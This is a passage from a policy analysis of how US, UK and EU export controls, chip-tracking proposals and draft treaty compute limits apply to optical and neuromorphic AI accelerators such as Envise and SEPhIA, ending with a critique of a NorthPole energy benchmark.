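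| Product | Digital processing unit | Score, digital units only | Score, all units | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-analogue optical chip | No | 0 | 5,240 | Not covered |
| Hybrid in one package | Yes | About 330 | 5,240 | Arguable, probably covered |
| Optical chip with separate companion | In the companion only | About 330 for the companion | 5,240 for the optical chip | Not covered |

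A chip outside 3A090 can still need a licence because another entry may describe it, including an older one that names optical computers. Even goods that no entry describes are restricted for certain uses and customers. For instance, BIS controls the export of any item subject to its rules if the exporter knows that it will help to make advanced chips in China.

### When no die counts towards performance density

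Performance density matters for chips that have a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. If a data-centre chip has a TPP of 2,000 and its relevant dies cover 300 square millimetres, its density is 6.7 and paragraph a.2 applies. At 400 square millimetres, the density is 5.0 and paragraph b.2 applies instead. At 800 square millimetres, the density is 2.5 and neither paragraph applies.

Only logic dies made with non-planar transistors count towards this area. The channel that carries current in a planar transistor lies flat along the silicon surface. In the FinFET, the most common non-planar type, the channel stands up like a fin, which lets manufacturers make transistors smaller without losing control of the current. Chipmakers generally switched to FinFETs at around the 16-nanometre generation, while 28-nanometre chips usually have planar transistors.

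BIS explained the calculation in answers published in December 2023. Exporters count all of a non-planar logic die, including any built-in memory. If logic dies are stacked, they count every level. They leave out high-bandwidth memory (the separate stacks of fast memory beside many AI processors) and all chiplets with planar transistors.

The maker of a photonic die has little reason to use the latest transistors. If the accompanying electronics are on a 28-nanometre die, the package may have no non-planar die. The applicable area is then zero, and the formula divides by zero. BIS's answers on performance density do not address this case.

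One solution is to treat the density of a package with no applicable area as undefined. The package then has no density "of 5.92 or more", or in any of the lower ranges, and is controlled only if its TPP is at least 4,800. This reading best fits the wording, and it suits a measure that covers only advanced manufacturing. The alternative is to reason that the density rises without limit as the area shrinks, so a package with no applicable area should pass any minimum. For example, a package with a TPP of 2,000 and one square millimetre of non-planar logic would already have a density of 2,000.

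The first solution would, oddly, let a designer take the package from an enormous density to none by moving a tiny control circuit from a FinFET die to a 28-nanometre one, without changing the optics that do nearly all the computing. The second would control a chip for lacking the advanced transistors that the formula measures. The first still seems the better reading, but an exporter would be wise to ask BIS, which has offered to respond to concrete examples.

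Any fast chip built entirely from older transistors would raise the same problem. Optical processors are more likely to raise it because their speed doesn't come from packing in more transistors. A 1,000-TOPS processor at 4 bits would score 4,000. If it had a digital processing unit and was for data centres, its status could depend entirely on this point.

### The presumption for foundries

A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed, and it may not know how fast they are or who will use them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) therefore requires a foundry or packaging company that exports an advanced logic chip to presume that the chip falls under paragraph 3A090.a and is for data centres. Unless the company can overcome this presumption, it must follow the licence requirements for such chips.

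The presumption depends on manufacturing instead of speed. It applies to logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. The company could overcome it in three ways under the text in force in August 2026:

1. An approved or authorised designer certifies that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and certifies that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
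3. An approved packaging company certifies the same.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The entry gives no figure for 2028. BIS (2026) postponed a tightening of the rules for authorised designers from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer must also apply for approved status, and its temporary authorisation ends 180 days after it applies.

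Photonic parts don't trigger the presumption by themselves. A die of waveguides and microrings isn't a logic chip, and 28-nanometre electronics are too old to qualify. A foundry could ship a package made only of these parts without the presumption applying, even if the optics performed thousands of trillions of operations per second.

An advanced digital die in the same package would trigger the presumption, but the transistor count would still exclude the optics. A small FinFET controller with 5 billion transistors would fall under the 30-billion limit whether it controlled a slow optical core or a very fast one. Envise, by contrast, exceeds the limit with 50 billion transistors, so if its digital dies come from an advanced process, a foundry would need the designer's certificate. That certificate should be easy to give, because Envise's TPP is about 1,000 at most.

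Foundries estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre. If the process fits 100 million and the die measures 400 square millimetres, the estimate is 40 billion, even if optical components take up half of the surface. In borderline cases the foundry can instead count transistors from the design file, which would bring this die's count down to 20 billion or fewer. Such overestimates should be rare, because most designs keep optics and advanced logic on separate dies.

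The presumption applies only to the foundry and the packaging company. Even if an optical processor passes the transistor test, a designer or distributor who exports it has to work out its classification from the entry itself, including the meaning of "digital".

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect as an interim final rule on 19 November 2026. Its main change to this entry gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the foundry presumption when a chip's designer is located in a country for which these chips need a licence. BIS wants oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

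Packaging companies expect the rule to affect them. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported that it sharply reduces the fast track through approved packaging companies, with consequences for Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers. According to the report, the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies elsewhere. An optical package with no advanced logic die would remain outside the presumption, so narrowing the fast track would not affect it.

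The destinations that require a licence also changed. The August text required a licence for paragraph 3A090.a chips worldwide, a requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded. BIS has restored the licence requirements for the earlier groups of restricted countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January for certain chips bound for China and Macau.

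The scoring system appears to be unchanged, since none of the changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concerns the TPP formula, the 4,800 and 1,600 thresholds or the words "digital processing units". Under the new rule, TPP also determines when a data centre that serves Chinese companies needs a licence, so the treatment of optical operations now matters for more than the sale of single chips.

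BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Makers of optical processors could use the comment period to ask whether analogue operations count. If BIS wanted to include these operations, it could reuse the method from the 2022 version, which multiplied speed in TOPS by eight.

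## The older export control on optical and neural computers

Entry 4A004 is an older entry on the same US list as 3A090 and covers three kinds of computer at any speed. Two of the names, "neural computers" and "optical computers", seem to describe a photonic spiking accelerator. The exporter has to work out whether the machine fits the legal definitions, which are narrower than the names suggest, but doesn't have to count operations.

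### Control by kind since at least 2001

*Category 4* reproduces the US list from 2001, which already included all three kinds. The neighboring entry, 4A003, generally covered only digital computers above 6,500 million theoretical operations per second, but the US controlled neural and optical computers whatever their performance.

Regulators have had to raise the limit for digital computers repeatedly. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) raised it from 16 to 29 "weighted teraflops", a measure based on 64-bit floating-point speed. BIS estimated that without another increase the next year, it would receive 600 more licence applications annually. By August 2026 the limit was 70. Entry 4A004 has no such limit, and the 2018 rule changed it only by moving its definitions from a general glossary into the entry.

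The entry has a counterpart in the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement meant to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms. Its member states, 42 in 2018, change the list by consensus and then put the changes into their own law.

### What counts as an optical or neural computer

In the eCFR's August 2026 text, an optical computer is one designed or modified to use light to represent data. Its "computational logic elements" must also be "based on directly coupled optical devices", but the entry doesn't explain either phrase.

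"Directly coupled" most naturally means that light from one device acts on the next without first becoming an electrical signal. "Computational logic elements" is harder to interpret. Read narrowly, it covers only the parts that make decisions, such as logic gates or the neurons in a spiking network. Read broadly, it covers any part that does arithmetic, including a weighting microring.

The Export Administration Regulations' *Definition of Terms* (2001) gives the broad reading some support, because it defines a "computing element" as the smallest unit that produces "an arithmetic logic result". But that was a different term, used for scoring digital computers. Entry 3A001 of the US list supports the narrow reading. It has a separate paragraph for devices that process signals through the interaction of sound and light, including by convolution, which is a form of multiplying and adding. That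 paragraph would be largely unnecessary if every device that did arithmetic with light were part of an optical computer. Export entries sometimes overlap, so this isn't conclusive, but the narrow reading seems better.

The control defines a neural computer as a computational device designed or modified to mimic one or more neurons. After "i.e.", it adds that the device is distinguished by its "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between many components, "based on previous data". Since "i.e." means "that is", a device that imitates neurons must also have hardware that can change its connections in response to earlier data, which is roughly what learning means.

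The reference to "numbers" is a small difficulty because most photonic chips have a fixed set of physical connections. But setting a weight to zero removes a connection in practice, so a chip with adjustable weights can probably meet this part of the definition.

The third kind, the systolic array computer, is less relevant. Engineers use "systolic array" for a grid of processing units that pass data to their neighbours, a common layout in AI chips. The legal definition, however, requires that the user can control the flow and modification of data at the level of logic gates. The adjustable interferometers in an optical mesh aren't logic gates in the usual sense.

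### Three designs under the definitions

SEPhIA is probably not an optical computer, because its neurons are transistor circuits between the optical layers. It would count as one on the broad reading, because light passes directly from the rings that write spikes to the rings that weight them.

SEPhIA is not clearly a neural computer either. Its circuits imitate neurons, but its weights come from software and stay fixed while the network runs. Loading weights learned elsewhere might count as changing them "based on previous data", but the definition would then cover nearly every phone with a neural processor, because the entry has no minimum speed. Regulators are unlikely to have intended this.

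The laser chips from Xidian University fit the optical definition much better, because light from the weighting mesh drives the laser neurons directly. But the chips perform only one layer of the network, so an exporter could argue that the complete machine isn't an optical computer. That argument would be weak for a network with several such layers in a row. The chips are probably not neural computers, because their weights also came from software.

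Using lasers as neurons is not enough by itself to bring a computer under the control. In El Srouji and colleagues' hybrid neuron, the signal becomes electrical before it reaches the laser, so the devices are not directly coupled in the ordinary sense.

The Shanghai microring chip is the closest of the three to a neural computer because it was trained in situ, although a desktop computer calculated every adjustment. The chip and the computer together can change connections based on previous data, but the chip alone can only accept new settings. Someone exporting the whole set-up would have a fairly weak case that it falls outside the definition. Exporting the chip alone might not avoid the control either, because 4A004 includes "specially designed" components. A chip that calculated its own weight changes would meet the definition more clearly, whether or not it used light.

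The table compares these results with TPP, which must be at least 1,600 for 3A090 to apply. The TPP scores assume 8-bit values for the two university chips and count all optical operations. The last row adds Lightmatter's Envise for comparison.

| Device | Optical computer | Neural computer | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPhIA | Probably not | Probably not | Far below 1,600 |
| Xidian laser chips | Arguable, probably yes | Probably not | About 20 |
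| Shanghai microring chip and its computer | Probably not | Arguable, probably yes | At most 13 |
| Envise | Probably not | No | 524 to 1,048 |

Envise is 26 times as fast as the Xidian mesh and can run a language model. Its transistors handle the steps between optical multiplications, so it isn't an optical computer on the narrow reading, and its score is too low for 3A090 to apply. A university could therefore need a licence to export 16 laser neurons, while a company could export a much more capable machine without one under either the optical computer entry or 3A090. Running Envise ten times faster might bring it within 3A090, but it still wouldn't count as an optical computer on the narrow reading.

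Under the older performance rule for digital computers, a processor that can't handle 64-bit floating-point numbers has a calculating rate of zero, according to the calculation method in the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025). An optical core working with 8-bit values would therefore add nothing to the score, however fast it was. The rule also applies only to digital computers, which by definition process data through a stored sequence of instructions that the user can change, and SEPhIA's analogue network has no such sequence.

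A designer can also change a machine's export control status without making it less powerful. Putting a photodetector and a small circuit between two optical layers would probably take the machine out of the optical category. Adding a circuit that lets the same machine learn could bring it back under 4A004 as a neural computer.

### Which exports need a US licence

The US licence requirement depends on the destination. BIS controls everything in 4A004 for national security reasons under "NS Column 2" of its country chart. That column includes China but leaves out most NATO members, Japan and Australia. A separate anti-terrorism control applies to a few other destinations.

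Orders worth up to $5,000 can qualify for a low-value exception if they go to certain countries, which don't include China. The limit was also $5,000 in 2001. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* bases an order's value on the selling price without shipping or the current market price, whichever is higher. A laboratory therefore couldn't qualify just by giving a partner a valuable prototype for free, although the market price of a one-off chip may be hard to establish.

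The current entry also has stricter paragraphs for computers that fit one of the three kinds and reach the "performance parameters" of 4A090, the entry for computers containing advanced chips. Exporters can't use the low-value exception for these computers, and in August 2026 the fastest group needed a licence for every destination. It isn't obvious how these paragraphs apply to an all-analogue machine. Entry 4A090 expressly includes analogue computers, but only if they contain a chip that reaches the limits in 3A090, which are for chips with digital processing units. So a fast all-analogue optical computer would probably stay under the ordinary 4A004 control.

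Components are covered only if they are specially designed for one of these computers. A laser-neuron chip could easily meet that condition, but a comb laser that its maker also sells for data links probably would not. Some parts can need a licence separately under 3A001, which covers modulators for analogue signals if the modulators run above 10 gigahertz with low optical loss and low drive voltage. BIS added them in 2018 because they are used to carry radio signals over optical fibre, but a fast photonic accelerator might need similar parts.

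Exporters normally classify their own products and can ask BIS for a ruling. The official text gives them little help, because entry 4A004 has only its three definitions, without examples like the vector processors and digital signal processors listed in 4A003. BIS generally keeps classification requests confidential, so even if a photonics company has obtained a ruling, its competitors may not know how BIS interpreted "directly coupled".

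### The UK and EU versions

The UK entry has the same number as the US one, and its definitions differ only in spelling. The UK government marks it as a Wassenaar control. The entry has no value limit and no counterpart to the stricter US paragraphs for fast machines. Listed goods need authorisation to leave the UK, although general licences can cover exports to some partners.

In the EU, the entry is part of Annex I, the common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced that list in November 2025. Exporting listed goods from the EU requires authorisation, but a general authorisation covers most of them for a few countries, including the US, Japan and the UK. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the update followed the Wassenaar list of December 2024. The Wassenaar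 Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) announced further changes to the lists weeks after the EU's update, so national versions can differ for months.

The EU list also covers controlled parts inside other products. For example, a factory camera containing an optical neural chip can need authorisation if the chip is the camera's "principal element" and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for other purposes. Authorities weigh the chip's quantity, value and the technical know-how involved. This rule could matter if European makers put photonic spiking chips into industrial equipment, one of the uses planned in Shanghai.

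The control covers designs and know-how as well as hardware. For SEPhIA, which exists only in simulation, the control on designs and know-how is more relevant. The EU's general rules exempt published information and basic scientific research from controls on technology, but the exemption doesn't cover the chip itself. The European Commission's text defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A published paper on a photonic accelerator can therefore circulate freely, but unpublished plans for a commercial version might not be exempt.

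### Kind and performance together

Controlling computers by kind avoids the problems of counting optical operations. However, the rule applies equally to a 16-neuron experiment and a data-centre machine, and it depends on engineering details that may have little to do with a machine's capabilities.

The newer US control on quantum computers, entry 4A906, combines the two approaches by naming the kind of machine and setting limits in a unit suited to it. A quantum computer with 34 to 99 working qubits (its basic units of information) is controlled only if its error rate for a standard operation is at most 1 in 10,000. The maximum error rate for control rises with the number of qubits, and machines with 2,000 or more are controlled whatever their error rate. Quantum annealers, which work differently, are exempt.

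An equivalent rule for optical computers could use the number of weights, the rate at which inputs change and the measured precision. It would exempt small laboratory devices and could cover hybrids if the definition no longer required direct optical coupling. Regulators would still have to decide how to measure each quantity, but they could choose measurements suited to optical hardware instead of converting everything to FLOP.

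Changing the Wassenaar definition requires consensus, which may be slow. The controls on quantum computers suggest a quicker route. The UK's entry has the same qubit and error limits as the American one but isn't marked as a Wassenaar control. Governments could likewise agree among themselves on new wording for optical computers and add it to their national lists.

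## Chip tracking, data-centre rules and proposed treaty limits

Exporters need a licence when they sell or ship a chip, whereas chip tracking follows the chip afterwards. Registers and inspections would work for optical hardware much as they do for GPUs. Checks that run on the chip need digital circuits, and an optical accelerator has those only in the electronics around its optical core, if it has them at all.

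### What each tracking method needs from the chip

A chip register records each chip's serial number, location and owner from manufacture to disposal. The chip only needs an identifier, such as a number on its package, and its owners must report sales and moves, so a register can cover an all-analogue optical chip as easily as a GPU. A register of GPUs would start with large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Optical processors are still so rare that a register could include nearly all of them from the start.

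Someone could copy a printed number onto another chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a stronger method, the physical unclonable function, which identifies a chip by tiny random differences from manufacturing but still needs research. Microrings might suit this method because no two have exactly the same resonance, although the reading equipment would have to correct for temperature.

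A location check by signal timing begins when a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and returns it, and the server measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

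If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. Slow equipment or an indirect cable route can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

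For a location check, the chip needs a protected key and a circuit that can calculate a signature. Nvidia's H100 has both. An analogue optical core has neither, and SEPhIA's network couldn't calculate a signature because it contains no binary numbers. The host, the digital computer that loads the weights and reads the results, could hold a key and answer the server. The check would then locate the host, but it would locate the optical chip only if something tied the two together, such as a small security circuit inside the optical package.

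Envise has plenty of room for a security block. One published design needs about 40,000 transistors, less than a millionth of the 50 billion in Envise's package. The maker would still have to build in the key during manufacture.

Firmware is the low-level software that operates a chip. Keys fused into Nvidia's H100 at the factory let the chip reject firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed and prove to an outside computer which firmware it is running. The H100 also has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power, which regulators could adapt to measure how much a chip computes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these counters as weak against a determined owner, because Nvidia built them for debugging.

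An optical core executes no instructions, so it has no firmware and nothing for such counters to count. In a matrix processor, the host can count operations indirectly from the number of input sets it sends to the core. A 128 × 128 core performs 32,768 operations on each set, so a billion sets come to about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations. In SEPhIA, spikes pass from one layer to the next without reaching the host, so the host can record only the inputs, the outputs and the running time.

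Software that recognises AI training from signals such as power, network traffic and accelerator activity would need new data for optical machines. In cooperative data centres, existing classifiers identify training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Another proposed signal is the share of a processor's instructions that are MACs. When light does the multiplying, those MACs do not appear among the host's instructions, so this signal misses most of the computation.

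Inspection needs only a label on each chip and access to the building. Inspectors count the chips and compare their numbers with the register. They would have to be able to recognise optical processors, because a product like Lightelligence's Tianshu card fits an ordinary server slot. In a stricter version, inspectors rerun part of a declared calculation and compare the results. Analogue noise makes an optical processor's results vary slightly from run to run, so inspectors would have to agree on a margin of error beforehand.

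| Method | What it needs | Optical core | Digital host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | An identifier | Yes | Yes |
| Location by timing | Secret key and signing circuit | No | Possible, but locates the host |
| Secure firmware and metering | Signed firmware and counters | No | Possible, with an indirect count |
| Inspection | A label and physical access | Yes | Yes |

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

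The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal to make exporters verify where their chips are, was not yet law on 8 December 2026. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In June Representative Bill Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

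Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The House had not yet voted on the bill. The June amendment is a good guide to how these requirements would work, although negotiators may have changed its terms since.

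Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress on suitable security methods and a year to issue a final rule. Exporters would then have to secure each covered product with a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo. The mechanism could be a periodic on-site audit, a periodic statement by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, a location check by signal timing, or another method the department accepts. The department could also keep a register of every covered product's location and current user.

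The amendment does not direct the department to require a remote off-switch or physical changes to hardware for location checks. An optical processor without security circuits could therefore comply through audits or company statements. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Six of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include short-notice inspections.

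The industry disputes that timing checks are practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account concerns GPUs, which already have the necessary circuits, so it is weak evidence about optical processors.

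The duty applies to control-list categories. The original bill, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), names entries 3A090 and 4A090 and two related ones. Huizenga's amendment has a similar list but adds "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". Without that phrase, the duty would have exactly the same limits as 3A090. It would not cover an all-analogue optical chip, however fast, and would cover a hybrid package only if its score were high enough.

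With the phrase, the answer is less certain. An optical processor that multiplies matrices as fast as a controlled GPU is functionally equivalent in the ordinary sense, whether or not it has a digital processing unit. But the mechanism has to detect illegal diversion, and if a chip needs no licence for a destination, its owner can usually send it there legally, so there is no diversion to detect. The phrase probably lets the department add fast optical chips by regulation, but an exporter could reasonably doubt that it covers them automatically.

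The amendment also requires the department to keep revising the list, but only to limit it to products for data centres. An optical chip for factory equipment would stay off the list. Laboratory devices that need a licence as optical or neural computers would also stay off it, because the list doesn't include entry 4A004.

### A "significant" volume of compute

BIS's November 2026 rule covers computing power that Chinese companies use remotely, without importing chips. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

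"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so 2,404 of them would exceed that threshold. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 would be enough.

The limit applies to capacity, not the amount of work done. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A customer running that much capacity at 50% utilisation would take about ten months to reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

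Data centres count as one if a network links them so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A Chinese customer with access to 7 million TPP at each of two linked sites would therefore exceed the limit, though neither site would do so alone. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts to provide such a service after it has received the chips. Data centres that did so before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

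The limits of 3A090 also affect this rule in two ways. The rule covers only chips and computers in 3A090, 4A090 and related entries, so a data centre equipped entirely with Envise processors would need no licence under it, although 11,451 of them would reach the same total at 16 bits. The total is also measured in TPP, so any optical processors that count towards it need a bit length.

Suppose a data centre gives a Chinese customer access to 2,000 A100s and 2,000 Envise processors. The A100s alone score 9.98 million, which is below the limit. If the Envise processors count at 8 bits, the total is 11.03 million, still below the limit. At 16 bits, the total is 12.08 million, which exceeds the limit, so the A100s need a licence. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up scores as key subjects for public comment, so BIS may clarify whether processors outside 3A090 count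 at all.

Unlike the training thresholds, this rule is also meant to address the use of finished models. BIS says it wants to keep certain chips out of data centres with enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. An optical data centre that did only inference would fall within that purpose but outside the rule's wording. The defence bill could strengthen the legal basis for controlling remote access. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the bill would oblige the Commerce Department to require a licence for such access.

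### Treaty limits in FLOP, FLOP/s and H100s

Proposals for international agreements would go further and limit training. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight such proposals. Four concentrate on verification and set no numerical limit. The other four are the compute-governance proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues discussed earlier, a draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

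| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The limits on total FLOP raise the same question as the EU's threshold. The other limits apply to a cluster's capacity, so they depend on each chip's speed. The next table converts these capacity limits into numbers of machines, counting every optical operation as a FLOP.

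| Limit | H100s | Envise processors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 242 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | About 101 | About 1,530 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | About 1,010 | About 15,300 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | About 10,100 | About 153,000 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | About 101,000 | About 1.5 million |

A strict reading of FLOP would leave out nearly all of the optical processors' work, so the numbers in the last column would be many times higher. A limit stated in H100s needs a rule for converting other chips. If the rule compares TPP, the limit is 242 Envise processors at 16 bits and 483 at 8 bits.

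Inspectors could instead rate an optical cluster by how long it takes to train a standard model. A cluster that takes as long as 16 H100s would count as 16 H100s, so inspectors would not have to define an optical operation. This would work for matrix processors that can take part in training. A chip like SEPhIA, which only runs trained networks, would need a separate test for inference.

One limit in *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for changes that increase an existing model's capabilities, whatever computation they take. It therefore applies equally to models modified on optical hardware, with no need to convert optical operations to FLOP.

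None of the eight proposals appears to specifically provide for new kinds of hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten's review sorts the proposed measures into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to interviews with staff, and none is about novel processors. The closest is a proposal by Scher and colleagues to control exports of some non-AI chips. A clause in one of the proposals could still be broad enough to include optical hardware, since the review's list of measures doesn't record every definition. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement must specify which chips to track, but they analyse only AI accelerators and don't distinguish between types.

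The technical literature has the same gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about their use and enforcing limits, but states that it does not systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical computing. It cites an argument that governing neuromorphic hardware is already urgent because these systems are leaving the laboratory, and describes the implications of quantum and optical hardware as less explored.

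The gap matters less for the two most common measures, on-site inspectors and a register of chip locations, which both work for optical chips. Each appears in seven of the eight proposals. Only four proposals include verification circuits on the chip, and only two would build limits on speed or precision into the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten also mention checks from outside the chip, such as power and network measurements, which might make up for missing security circuits, but they leave open whether such checks can cover every case. As a last resort, inspectors can cut power to a whole facility, which stops optical processors as well as GPUs.

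### Foundries, lasers, packaging and electricity

Tracking GPUs is practical largely because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC produces nearly all advanced logic chips, that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and that one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines for printing the finest circuits. An agreement could require tracking each new chip from the factory to an approved data centre and, if necessary, halting production.

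A photonic die doesn't depend on most of this supply chain. Its microrings are micrometres across, so older factories can print them without ASML's most advanced machines. Photonic foundries make parts for optical data links, a much larger business than optical computing. A rule that covered all their output would burden telecommunications for little benefit. A narrower rule could use the design file, which the foundry needs anyway. BIS already lets foundries count transistors from such files, and foundries could count weighting rings or interferometers in the same way. A die with 16,000 of these components in a regular grid is unlikely to be part of a data link.

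Tracking laser purchases would help regulators oversee only some designs. A SEPhIA machine holding a billion weights would need about 8 million comb lasers, one per tile, and no supplier could overlook such an order. Matrix processors such as Envise get much more computing from their light. Envise uses 1.6 watts of optical power for 65,536 weights, and its laser purchases would be hard to distinguish from those for data links.

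Packaging looks more promising because aligning the lasers and combining the optical die with its electronics takes specialised equipment. A package with only photonics and older electronics doesn't trigger the US foundry presumption, but an agreement could require packaging companies to check any package with more than a set number of optical weights. Regulators would first need to find out how many companies can do this work, because the case for oversight is much weaker if there are hundreds.

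For the next few years, an optical accelerator's electronics may be easier to oversee than its optical computation. A large installation would have to keep reloading a large model's weights, so it would probably need high-bandwidth memory from the same three companies that supply GPU makers. If it followed Envise's design, it would also need advanced digital dies. Existing supply-chain monitoring could detect those purchases without a definition of an optical operation.

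Electricity use is a poor guide to how much an optical machine computes. Analysts can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, equivalent to 10,000 H100s, in satellite images, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 151,000 Envise processors drawing 12 megawatts, so today's optical hardware would be no harder to detect. A future design that used a tenth of the power would need about 1.2 megawatts for the same capacity, and its cooling would resemble that of a hospital or supermarket.

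Inspectors could still use an electricity meter inside a declared facility, but they would need a separate conversion factor for each kind of optical processor. A conversion factor would not be enough for SEPhIA because its lasers stay on throughout, so the meter would show how long the machine had been on but not how many spikes it had processed.

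## IBM's NorthPole and the argument that neuromorphic chips escape FLOP rules

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that compute rules fail for neuromorphic chips, which borrow features from the brain, whether or not the chips use light. They say these chips compute only when an event such as a spike arrives, so FLOP don't describe their work, and a powerful system could stay below any limit stated in FLOP. They conclude that compute thresholds are "inapplicable". Their main evidence is a test of IBM's NorthPole chip, but NorthPole isn't a spiking chip, and IBM publishes its operation rate.

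### The benchmark

In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards in one server. The cards drew 672 watts and generated 28,356 tokens per second, which is about 42 tokens per joule. Nvidia's H100 produced 0.58 tokens per joule in its lowest-latency setting, so NorthPole was 72.7 times as efficient.

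The settings differed in two ways. NorthPole served 28 requests at once (a batch size of 28), while the H100 served one. A GPU uses much less energy per token with a larger batch, because it fetches the weights from memory once for all the requests. NorthPole and the GPUs all used 4-bit weights, but NorthPole used 4-bit activations (the values passed between layers) while the GPUs used 16-bit activations, because the researchers knew of no GPU software for 4-bit activations. Kashif and colleagues mistakenly give the GPU weights as 16-bit.

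| Processor | Batch size | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 0.99 | 42.19 | – |
| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 0.58 | 72.7 times |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 8.8 times |
| L4 (a low-power GPU) | 64 | 46.34 | 19.18 | 2.2 times |

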